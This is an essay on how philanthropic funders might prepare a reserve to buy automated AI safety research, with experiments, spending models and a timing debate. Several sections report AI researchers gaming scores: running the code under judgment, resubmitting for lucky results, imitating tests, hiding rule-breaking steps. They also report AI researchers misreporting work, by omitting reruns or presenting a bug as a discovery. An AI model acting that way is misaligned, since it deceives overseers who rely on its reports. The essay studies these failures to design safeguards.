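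A funder in a hurry would therefore put most of the money into monitoring and audits, which are useful but do little to answer the conceptual questions.

### When the score improves and safety does not

An AI system that works towards a score may learn to raise the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. If it is rewarded for finding distinct failures in a model, it could produce thousands of trivial ones. The same critic argued that, because $100 million is a sizeable part of all the money available for reducing extreme risks from AI, doing very well on any such measure should mean removing a sizeable part of the risk.

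Hobbhahn accepts that this may happen, and proposes looking for sturdier measures and treating it as a good reason to stop the programme if AI systems game all of them. This works well early on, when learning that a measure is bad costs $5 million. It is less reassuring later, because a larger search can find loopholes that a smaller one missed. A measure might work at $10 million but fail at $100 million, after the funder has paid. A second test hidden from the AI systems doing the research would help, and the best recent experiments used one.

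### What AI researchers have managed so far

In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described an experiment on whether a strong model can learn well from a weaker teacher. The teacher stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it possibly could.

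Two human researchers spent seven days refining known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. The copies worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, including the training runs, or $22 an hour.

The methods worked less well on kinds of task that the AI researchers had not seen. The best method scored 0.94 for mathematics but 0.47 for programming, and the second-best made programming performance worse. Anthropic also tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. That test covered only one idea, so it is weak evidence against automated research in general. Still, a funder who had paid for the work because of the 0.97 score would not have had a method shown to work in an AI company's production training.

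Some of the AI researchers also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to always give that answer. Another ran the code the student was supposed to judge, then read off the results. Anthropic found and disqualified these entries.

The August experiment by Chen and colleagues dealt with ten familiar failures, among them deception, flattery, and obeying harmful requests that someone has disguised to get past a model's rules. For each failure, copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model and saw how the model did on three to five tests. The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

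(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 closed half the gap to 1.0. The experimenters combined the tests using a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so the AI researchers gained nothing by improving only on an easy one. A method also failed if it made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

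For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a hidden test. The methods chosen for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Human experts suggested methods for seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human one every time, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the AI researchers, because the 28 experts had up to eight hours each and could not test their ideas, whereas the AI researchers could pick the best of about 150 attempts. More surprisingly, AI researchers did no better when they started from an expert's idea.

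A small trial on a commercial model may be the most useful part for a funder. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as the AI researcher, trained an early version of Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The trained model came close to the released version's scores on the same ten failures. This was a clear advance on April's attempt with Sonnet 4. However, other failures might have remained or got worse.

The experimenters still found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 records of the AI researchers' work, or about 38 records. Some of the AI researchers resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others made training data that imitated a test, or hid a step that broke the rules.

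AI systems did much worse when they had to invent something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to find a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper. After adjusting for Sol's slower training, Epoch credited Sol with 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 with none. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance gave them a better score, and Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still failed to match its result, so the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as coming up with one.

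Epoch also tests AI on its own staff's work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for using AI systems to check research.

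*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in an October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. However, Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if a person had submitted it. In one trial, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported this as an important discovery about the models, and anyone who read only its conclusions would have believed it. AI was more reliable at basic charts, which Epoch dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right at the first try. Epoch's staff now leave part of that work to AI.

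These trials suggest that a funder could already buy useful work on safety problems that have several good tests. They give much less reason to buy work that depends on noticing what matters.

### What it takes to trust a result

For a problem with good tests, a result deserves some trust if the AI researchers could neither see nor alter the final test, if the method also works on other models, and if a person has read and understood the method. Chen and colleagues came fairly close to meeting these conditions. They used the operating system to block the AI researchers' access to the hidden data, and made each one describe its method in a short paper before anyone saw the results. AI monitors then compared the paper with the code. But a monitor that approved the code was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the researchers, so both could easily have missed the same problems.

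These safeguards don't solve the problem that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes. Even if the AI systems are not sabotaging anything and a solution exists, their research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, because much important alignment work has no clear test and people judge it badly. A company would then build its next AI in the false belief that it was safe, whereas if the research had failed outright, the company would know that it had no solution. If each new model's safety assessment had a 5% chance of a serious hidden error, the chance of at least one such error in six generations would be about 26%.

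Checking takes a lot of human time, even where people are good at it. Suppose a funder pays for 60,000 runs like those in the August experiment, and a person spends one eight-hour day checking the best method from each. That would take 480,000 hours and, at $150 an hour, cost $72 million, not much less than the AI labour and chips. Finding enough people would be harder than paying them. About 600 people did technical safety work in 2025, and together they work about 576,000 hours in six months, so checking a single $100 million purchase would take up five-sixths of their time. Checking $10 billion worth would take 50,000 people over the same six months.

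People could check a random sample instead. If 2.4% of the results involved cheating, a sample of 125 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one case. The sample would show roughly how common cheating was, but not which of the other 59,875 results to throw away. It also would not catch errors that the checkers can't see.

Better AI may help people check safety research faster. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Their task was to speed up a training script, where progress is easy to measure, so the gain might be smaller for checking research. Assumptions about such gains can be badly wrong. In an earlier METR trial that Cotra described to 80,000 Hours, AI made programmers slower.

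OpenAI's use of AI gives some idea of how much AI labour one person can direct. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that researchers there spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. If 600 people spent at that rate every day for six months, they would use $2.5 billion, a quarter of a $10 billion reserve. Only the heaviest users spend that much, and they work at a company with excellent tools and plenty of chips. The agents also completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, so their users still had a lot to correct.

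### Why faster spending buys less

Even if checking took no time, a funder would usually get less research by spending the same money faster. Some insights have to come in sequence, because researchers need the result of one experiment to design the next one well. Experiments also take time. When Chen and colleagues moved to larger models and worked on all ten failures at once, they let the AI researchers run for a week on each model.

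AI researchers working in parallel also repeat one another's ideas. In April, Anthropic's nine AI researchers reached more than four times the human score when given different starting points. Without different starting points, they soon settled on similar ideas and reached just under three times the human score. However, the August experiment found no link between how widely the AI researchers explored and how well they did.

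Even if no idea were repeated, more attempts at one problem would improve the best idea only slowly. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 150 will on average be about 2.65 standard deviations better than a typical idea, and the best of 1,500 about 3.35. Ten times as many attempts would therefore increase the best idea's margin over a typical one by roughly a quarter.

Economists have a simple way to describe such effects. Suppose that research output per month grows as monthly spending to the power λ, a number between 0 and 1. A budget B spread over T months allows B/T a month, so the total output is

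T × (B/T)^λ = B^λ × T^(1−λ)

With λ = 0.5, ten times the money produces 3.2 times the output, and halving the time cuts output by 29%. The next table shows the results for other values of λ. Its last column compares spending a budget in six months with spending it evenly over five years.

| λ | Output from ten times the money | Output lost if the time halves | Output lost in six months compared with five years |
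|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.8 times | 41% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 29% | 68% |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 16% | 44% |
| 1 | 10 times | None | None |

There seems to be no published estimate of λ for automated safety research. Gan's takeoff model assumes that the effect of computing power on research follows a square root, which amounts to λ = 0.5. Economists who study ordinary research often assume 0.75 or 1, because past data rarely let them separate duplicated work from ideas getting harder to find. These figures may not apply to AI. Thousands of copies of one model would probably produce more similar ideas than thousands of people do, which would lower λ. But the copies can also share results immediately, which would raise it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a hint that λ is below 1. The company found that its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments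 with AI, but it did not expect overall progress to increase as much, because research has many other bottlenecks.

Scaling grants could supply the missing estimates. If a team finds 100 serious failures with $3 million and 200 with $10 million over the same length of time, λ is log 2 / log 3.33, or about 0.58. With the same λ, the team would find about 750 with $100 million. The funder could then decide whether finding 550 more failures was worth another $90 million.

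A low λ weakens the case for a reserve, but less so if AI improves quickly. In the table, a dollar is assumed to buy equally good AI labour at any time. A funder who squeezes five years of spending into a six-month window can do as well as one who spreads it out if AI labour in the window achieves enough more per dollar. It would have to achieve ten times as much if λ = 0.5, about twice as much if λ = 0.75, and a thousand times as much if λ = 0.25. Tenfold seems quite possible if the window opens several years from now, but much less so if it opens in 2027.

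Funders can make up for having less time by funding more problems. If they divide the money equally among n problems that don't overlap, the total output becomes B^λ × (nT)^(1−λ), so doubling the number of problems cancels out the loss from halving the time. This helps only while there are more problems worth solving, each with good tests and someone to check the results, so ten well-measured failures are a small start.

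### Getting results into use

A published training method protects people only once an AI company uses it. The company first has to reproduce the result on its own model and check that the method doesn't damage anything else. April's best method got no further than this stage. Under Hobbhahn's plan, the grant's recipients would publish enough detail for others to copy the method, then help companies install it or join a company and install it themselves.

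Some results take longer to adopt than others. A company can add a better monitor to a model that customers are already using. An audit may only reveal a problem that the company still has to fix, and a new training method often has to wait for the next model. If a company starts a suitable training run every two months and needs a month to test a method beforehand, a new method will wait two months on average. In the earlier example with invented inputs, losing two months at the end of a six-month window would halve useful spending.

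The August experiment gives some hope of a shorter wait. The 2,400 examples in the Opus 4.8 trial were a hundredth to a thousandth of what published recipes for open-weight models use at this stage, so a company could probably add them to its existing training without much trouble. But two of the three experimenters belonged to Anthropic or its fellows programme and were working on Anthropic's own model. Outsiders would have to persuade a company to try the method. The company might refuse if the method made its product slightly less capable, which is possible even for a method that passed the August experiment, because the experiment rejected methods only when the loss was statistically clear.

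Companies also have few people to do the testing. OpenAI says its staff still judge which ideas to pursue and whether to release a model. If a company put 100 people on testing outside results, and each result took one person two weeks, they could test 1,300 in six months. A $100 million purchase of the kind described above would give them 60,000 to test. Unless the funder had already chosen the best few hundred, most of that research would still be unread when the window closed.

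## Building spending capacity before the window opens

A funder can do much of the slow work before the window opens. In the earlier example with four ways of spending, an unprepared funder spends $2.6 billion of a $10 billion reserve if a six-month window leaves five useful months. To illustrate how much preparation might add, the next table includes a funder who has already vetted existing organisations, started new ones and signed a contract for a cluster. The full monthly rates are the same as before, and all the inputs are again invented.

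| Way of spending | Lead time (months) | Ramp time (months) | Spent without preparation ($m) | Spent with preparation ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing organisations | 0.5 instead of 1 | 2 | 600 | 700 |
| New organisations | 1 instead of 4 | 2 instead of 6 | 8 | 300 |
| API use | 0.5 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Rented cluster | 0.5 instead of 5 | 1 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Total | | | 2,608 | 7,000 |

With only three useful months, the prepared funder would still spend $3.4 billion, more than the unprepared one would in five. But the cluster accounts for $4 billion of the $4.4 billion gain, and its full rate of $1 billion a month is the most doubtful number in the table. A newcomer could more plausibly order $175 million a month, which would reduce spending on the cluster to $700 million and the five-month total to $3.7 billion.

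### Agreeing when to release the money

Hesitating for one of the five useful months costs the unprepared funder $0.7 billion and the prepared one $1.8 billion. So the funder should first settle who may release the money and on what evidence. A written rule could name three people and let any two of them release the first payment within, say, 72 hours.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra suggested that a funder assign someone to test repeatedly whether AI can do its grantees' work, from Redwood's control research to Forethought's strategy papers. AI will probably become good at some of this work long before the rest, so the funder may need a separate trigger for each kind. Cotra gave the example that if AI turned out to be very good at mathematics, a funder could move its technical grants towards more mathematical safety research. AI already seems to be that good at mathematics, judging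 by OpenAI's October manuscripts.

A few staff and some use of AI models might cost $2 million a year. An older calculation suggests that a reliable trigger is worth much more than that. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) calculates how a single funder should spread its spending before the arrival of AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In one version, the funder gets a "fire alarm" and spends 10% of its money in the last six months, which raises the paper's measure of success by 36% compared with no alarm. An alarm a year ahead, with 20% of the money to spend, raises it by 56%.

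A false alarm would cost the prepared funder about $200 million in the first month, three times what it would cost the unprepared one, because more of its spending starts at once. On the same assumptions as before, acting immediately is better if there is more than about a 10% chance that the window has opened. The rule can also miss an open window if AI companies keep their best results private and the funder's tests run on older models.

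Donors can also cause delay if they want to approve a billion-dollar payment themselves. In *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures*, an October 2026 podcast episode from Forethought, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue that wealthy donors should consider handing decisions about much of their giving to other people. A donor who had done so could not hold up a payment, even a bad one.

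### Recipients who can start at once

A funder could vet organisations now and sign conditional grants, which pay out only if the funder declares the window open. Each agreement would settle the budget, the reports the funder expects and the recipient's right to publish. Lawyers would finish their checks before anyone needed the money. One grantmaker spending two weeks on each recipient would need about two and a half years to cover 60 recipients.

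In the table, this saves two weeks and adds only $100 million. A funder whose ordinary process is slow would save more time. If approval took eight weeks and the recipient then needed two more to start, existing organisations would use about $330 million in the five months instead of $700 million.

Lists of vetted recipients become outdated. If a fifth of the entries become unreliable each year, because a leader leaves or advances in AI make the research plan obsolete, only about half are still reliable after three years. Spending two days rechecking each recipient every six months would keep one grantmaker busy all year. Recipients might also start hiring because of a conditional promise, as the Future Fund's grantees did with firmer promises, so the agreement should say plainly that the money may never come.

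Some funders are already adding staff for this kind of work. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and makes grants in AI safety and nuclear weapons policy, wants to grow from 35 to 70 employees, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 449*, and is looking for a chief operating officer to run the expansion. If each new employee costs $200,000 a year, the expansion would cost $7 million a year. A funder can also use evaluators from Lightcone Commons, which has completed its first round of grants and lets donors join or leave at any time. But the platform has little reason to recruit enough evaluators for a $10 billion reserve that might never arrive.

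New organisations gain more from an early start than existing ones do from vetting, but they cost far more. Funding twenty at $3 million a year each would cost $60 million a year. If the window opened after three years, the funder would have paid $180 million to be able to spend another $292 million. That is poor value unless the organisations do useful research in the meantime, which is a good reason to choose them by the same standard as any other grant.

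### Chips and models held ready

A funder that signs for a cluster early has to pay for it until the window opens. If it rents 20,000 chips at $12 per chip-hour and sublets them at $8, it loses $58 million a month, or about $700 million a year. If rents fall and it can sublet them for only $4, the loss doubles.

On the first set of terms, a cluster that costs $1 billion a month would lose $4 billion for each year of waiting, as much as the funder could spend on it during the window. Holding that much capacity makes sense only if the funder can sublet at close to cost or expects the window within months. With tenants on staggered three-month leases, the cluster would also take three months to reach its full spending rate, so the funder could spend only $3 billion on it in the window instead of $4 billion. The modest cluster described earlier, with a right to expand, is a more sensible plan.

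An access agreement with an AI company is much cheaper, and might cost little beyond legal fees and a prepaid order. The table's figure of $2 billion for API use over the five months is based on the funder having a suitable model from the first day. If customers had to wait nine weeks, as they did for a model of Mythos Preview's class, API use would absorb about $1 billion. An agreement that removed that wait would be worth more to the funder than vetting and seeding combined. It would still fail if a government suspended access, so grantees would need backup models.

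### Practising with AI labour

Cotra wanted AI companies to raise their safety spending gradually because sudden changes of course in a large company face "big headwinds", and the same reasoning applies to funders and their grantees. Suppose the field spends $1 billion a year on safety and 5% of it, or $50 million, goes to AI labour. The full rate for API use in the table is $6 billion a year, 120 times as much. Reaching that rate would take about seven years if spending on AI labour doubled every year, or about two if it grew tenfold every year.

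In Cotra's example, the window was six years away. If spending on AI labour doubled every year, it would reach $3.2 billion a year by then, and the remaining jump would be small. If the window opens in 2027, spending could grow at most tenfold beforehand, so even a well-prepared funder would then need to increase it about twelvefold.

Spending more of an existing budget on AI labour doesn't increase the total, but it leaves less for salaries. Grantees may also use AI credits just because they have them. To guard against this, a funder can check what each additional dollar bought, as it would before enlarging a scaling grant, and slow the increase if the results are poor. Otherwise it could spend part of the reserve on models that are not yet good enough.

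A funder could test its whole spending process with a yearly rehearsal. On a date that its staff don't know in advance, it would release $50 million to recipients on its list and require them to spend it on AI labour within a month. If hurried grants do 20% less good than ordinary ones, each rehearsal wastes the equivalent of $10 million. In return, the funder learns how long the process really takes and what causes delays. For example, a bank might query the transfers, or an AI company might cap how much a new account can use in a day.

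A rehearsal cannot reproduce the fear of losing $1 billion, or a market in which every AI company wants the same chips. Its results would also be misleadingly good if the funder always gave the money to its most capable grantees.

### Releasing the reserve in stages

Even if everything goes well, the prepared funder spends slowly at first, which makes it easier to act on weak evidence. The next table follows the earlier one month by month.

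| Useful months so far | Total spent ($bn) | Share of a $10 billion reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 16% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 34% |
| 4 | 5.2 | 52% |
| 5 | 7.0 | 70% |

The best time for a serious review is therefore within the first month, when the AI systems have already produced some results and 98% of the money is still unspent. A second review could come before the end of the second month. At each review, the reviewers would check whether outsiders had been able to reproduce a sample of the finished research.

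Reviews can use up the time that the other preparations saved. If the funder stopped all spending for two weeks at each of three reviews, it would lose six weeks in which it could have spent $2.7 billion. It would do better to keep spending at the current rate during a review and stop only if the reviewers decide against continuing. The funder is also likely to continue when it should stop, since people who have just spent $1.6 billion may not want to hear that the alarm was false. Someone outside the funder should therefore have the power to stop the next payment.

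### How much to give before the window

All of this assumes that the funder has kept most of its money. MacAskill and Davidson argued for this in Forethought's July episode. They thought a donor who takes transformative AI seriously could plausibly multiply an investment 10 to 100 times, because markets have not priced it in. They also expected donors who adapt faster than large institutions to find "crazy philanthropic bargains" once thinking became cheap. They did not regard the arrival of AGI as a deadline for giving. They said the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, presumably because today's best projects can use all the money a small donor has.

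According to Carol N, MacAskill suggested in a draft that a large donor might give 5% of their current budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, which had seen the draft, prefers 30% to 50%. MacAskill does not seem to have published the draft or a reply to these critics, though the October episode again discusses buying AI labour during the intelligence explosion and adds the question of what money could do afterwards.

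The next table puts these proposals beside Cook and Corlouer's, ignoring any growth in the donor's investments.

| Proposal | Share given each year | Given from $10 billion by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's draft | About 1.5% | $0.5 billion |
| Manifund | About 10% to 18% | $3 billion to $5 billion |
| Cook and Corlouer | 5% to 35% | $1.6 billion to $7.7 billion |

Cook and Corlouer recommended the highest spending rates, 25% to 35%, for a median AGI date of 2030. The fire alarm also increased their recommended spending in earlier years, which they had not expected. This is probably because the chance of success in their model follows an S-shaped curve. Early spending gets the field to the steep part, where a last-minute push does the most good. On that reasoning, having a good plan for the window does not justify giving less now. But they assumed safety funders held about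 $4 billion, growing by 20% a year at first and more slowly later. With MacAskill's returns, waiting would look better.

Another informal analysis from 2026 reaches a similar conclusion based on high investment returns. Safety funding will rise once donors can sell their shares, so a donor whose wealth rises and falls with the value of those shares does more good by giving now, while funding is scarcer. If investments double every year, about $2 billion set aside today would fund $1 billion a year of spending for eight years, because the unspent money keeps growing. That is a small part of the $40 billion to $100 billion that AI safety may eventually receive, so the field could spend a good deal more now and still have a large reserve.

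The trigger, the extra grantmakers, the twenty new organisations and the yearly rehearsal would together cost about $120 million a year, or roughly $360 million by the end of 2029. That is less than MacAskill's 5% of a $10 billion reserve, which would be $500 million. Adding a 20,000-chip cluster and subletting it at a loss would bring the total to about $2.5 billion, or 25% of the reserve, near the bottom of Manifund's range.

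### What the two sides disagree about

Carol N's main argument assumes that a donation does good in proportion to its share of all the giving at the time. On that assumption, waiting is better when

s × R × a > G

where s is the chance that money can still do good later, R is how many times the donor's investment grows, a is how many times more a dollar achieves with later AI, and G is how many times total giving grows.

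In Carol N's example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year supplies half of all funding. If the donor waits, the $1 billion becomes $10 billion, but the $100 billion a year that other donors are expected to give also grows tenfold, to $1 trillion. So R is 10 and G is about 500. Even if the money is certain to be useful later, each dollar would have to achieve about 50 times as much as it does now.

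That example counts too much competing money. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the two listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations, but most of their money will go to causes other than AI safety. Suppose safety receives between $40 billion and $100 billion at today's prices, spread over ten years, and that this amount also grows tenfold. Total giving then rises to between $50 billion and $110 billion a year, including the donor's $10 billion. G is between 25 and 55, and a dollar needs to achieve only 2.5 to 5.5 times as much. This is less than the tenfold improvement in AI labour that would justify concentrated spending at λ = 0.5.

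The two sides disagree less about returns than they appear to. One reader of Carol N's essay doubted that anyone could know in advance that AI shares would do so well. Manifund defended MacAskill on this point, noting how well some obvious AI investments had done in the past couple of years. But it argued that philanthropic giving would grow even more. Future donors mostly hold the same shares, so a rise in the share price increases both R and G. High returns therefore favour waiting only for a donor who earns higher returns than the other donors.

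A crash in the value of AI companies would hurt them all at once. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One said that Claude's estimate was 10% and that their own guess would have been higher, if anything. Such a fall would turn $10 billion into $2 billion, less than even the unprepared funder could spend in five months. Another respondent thought the fall might not matter much, since money would be worth far less to AI safety if AI had stalled. But a funder with two years left on a lease would still have to pay the rent, so it should keep enough cash to cover every contract it has signed.

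A commenter on a forum copy of Carol N's essay quotes an objection from Mowshowitz. If AI goes badly, he argues, people will be dead or will have lost control before the money is of any use. If it goes well, funding will be abundant and the best chances to change the outcome will have passed. He therefore wants donors who expect an intelligence explosion soon to spend as fast as they can, and adds that investing in AI may speed up the problem. The commenter also noticed that MacAskill hardly talks about risk in the episode.

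This is a strong objection to keeping money until after the intelligence explosion, but a weaker one to Cotra's kind of reserve, which a funder spends before AI becomes uncontrollable. Even so, a funder who sees an even chance of missing the window should set s at 0.5, which doubles the improvement in AI labour needed to justify waiting.

Carol N argues that MacAskill and Mowshowitz disagree because they want different things from the money. MacAskill thinks the futures humanity could have if it survives vary enormously in value, so steering towards the best ones matters more than preventing extinction. A donor who agrees can wait until it is clearer how to influence which future humanity gets. For a donor who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe, money that arrives after the dangerous period has no value, however much it has grown.

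The rest of the dispute is about how much money spent later can achieve, and how much of that depends on work done now. MacAskill accepts that some things cannot wait, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, discusses which problems people can leave to a later, trustworthy superintelligence. Cotra would start now on the work that AI can speed up least. People need years to get used to an idea such as a treaty between the US and China to slow AI down, and red tape makes government bodies slower than companies to adopt AI. The commenter who quoted Mowshowitz gave more physical examples: growing crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories.

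Carol N also thinks donors could already spend much more than MacAskill's estimate, which put today's good opportunities at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Carol N pointed to the $20 billion that would go into the 2026 US elections, but US law bars charities from supporting candidates, so much of the money in question could not be spent that way. Carol N also suggested $100 million for Manifund's own regranting programme, but that suggestion comes from an organisation that would gain from it. Neither example shows that AI safety research could absorb several billion dollars before 2030.

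Funders can test this part of the dispute before the window opens. If vetted teams in a rehearsal can use ten times their normal computing budget within a month and still produce work that outsiders can reproduce, organisations need less time to grow than Carol N fears, and a funder can keep more in reserve. If most teams can't, waiting will not fix the problem, and the funder should spend more now on building teams that can.
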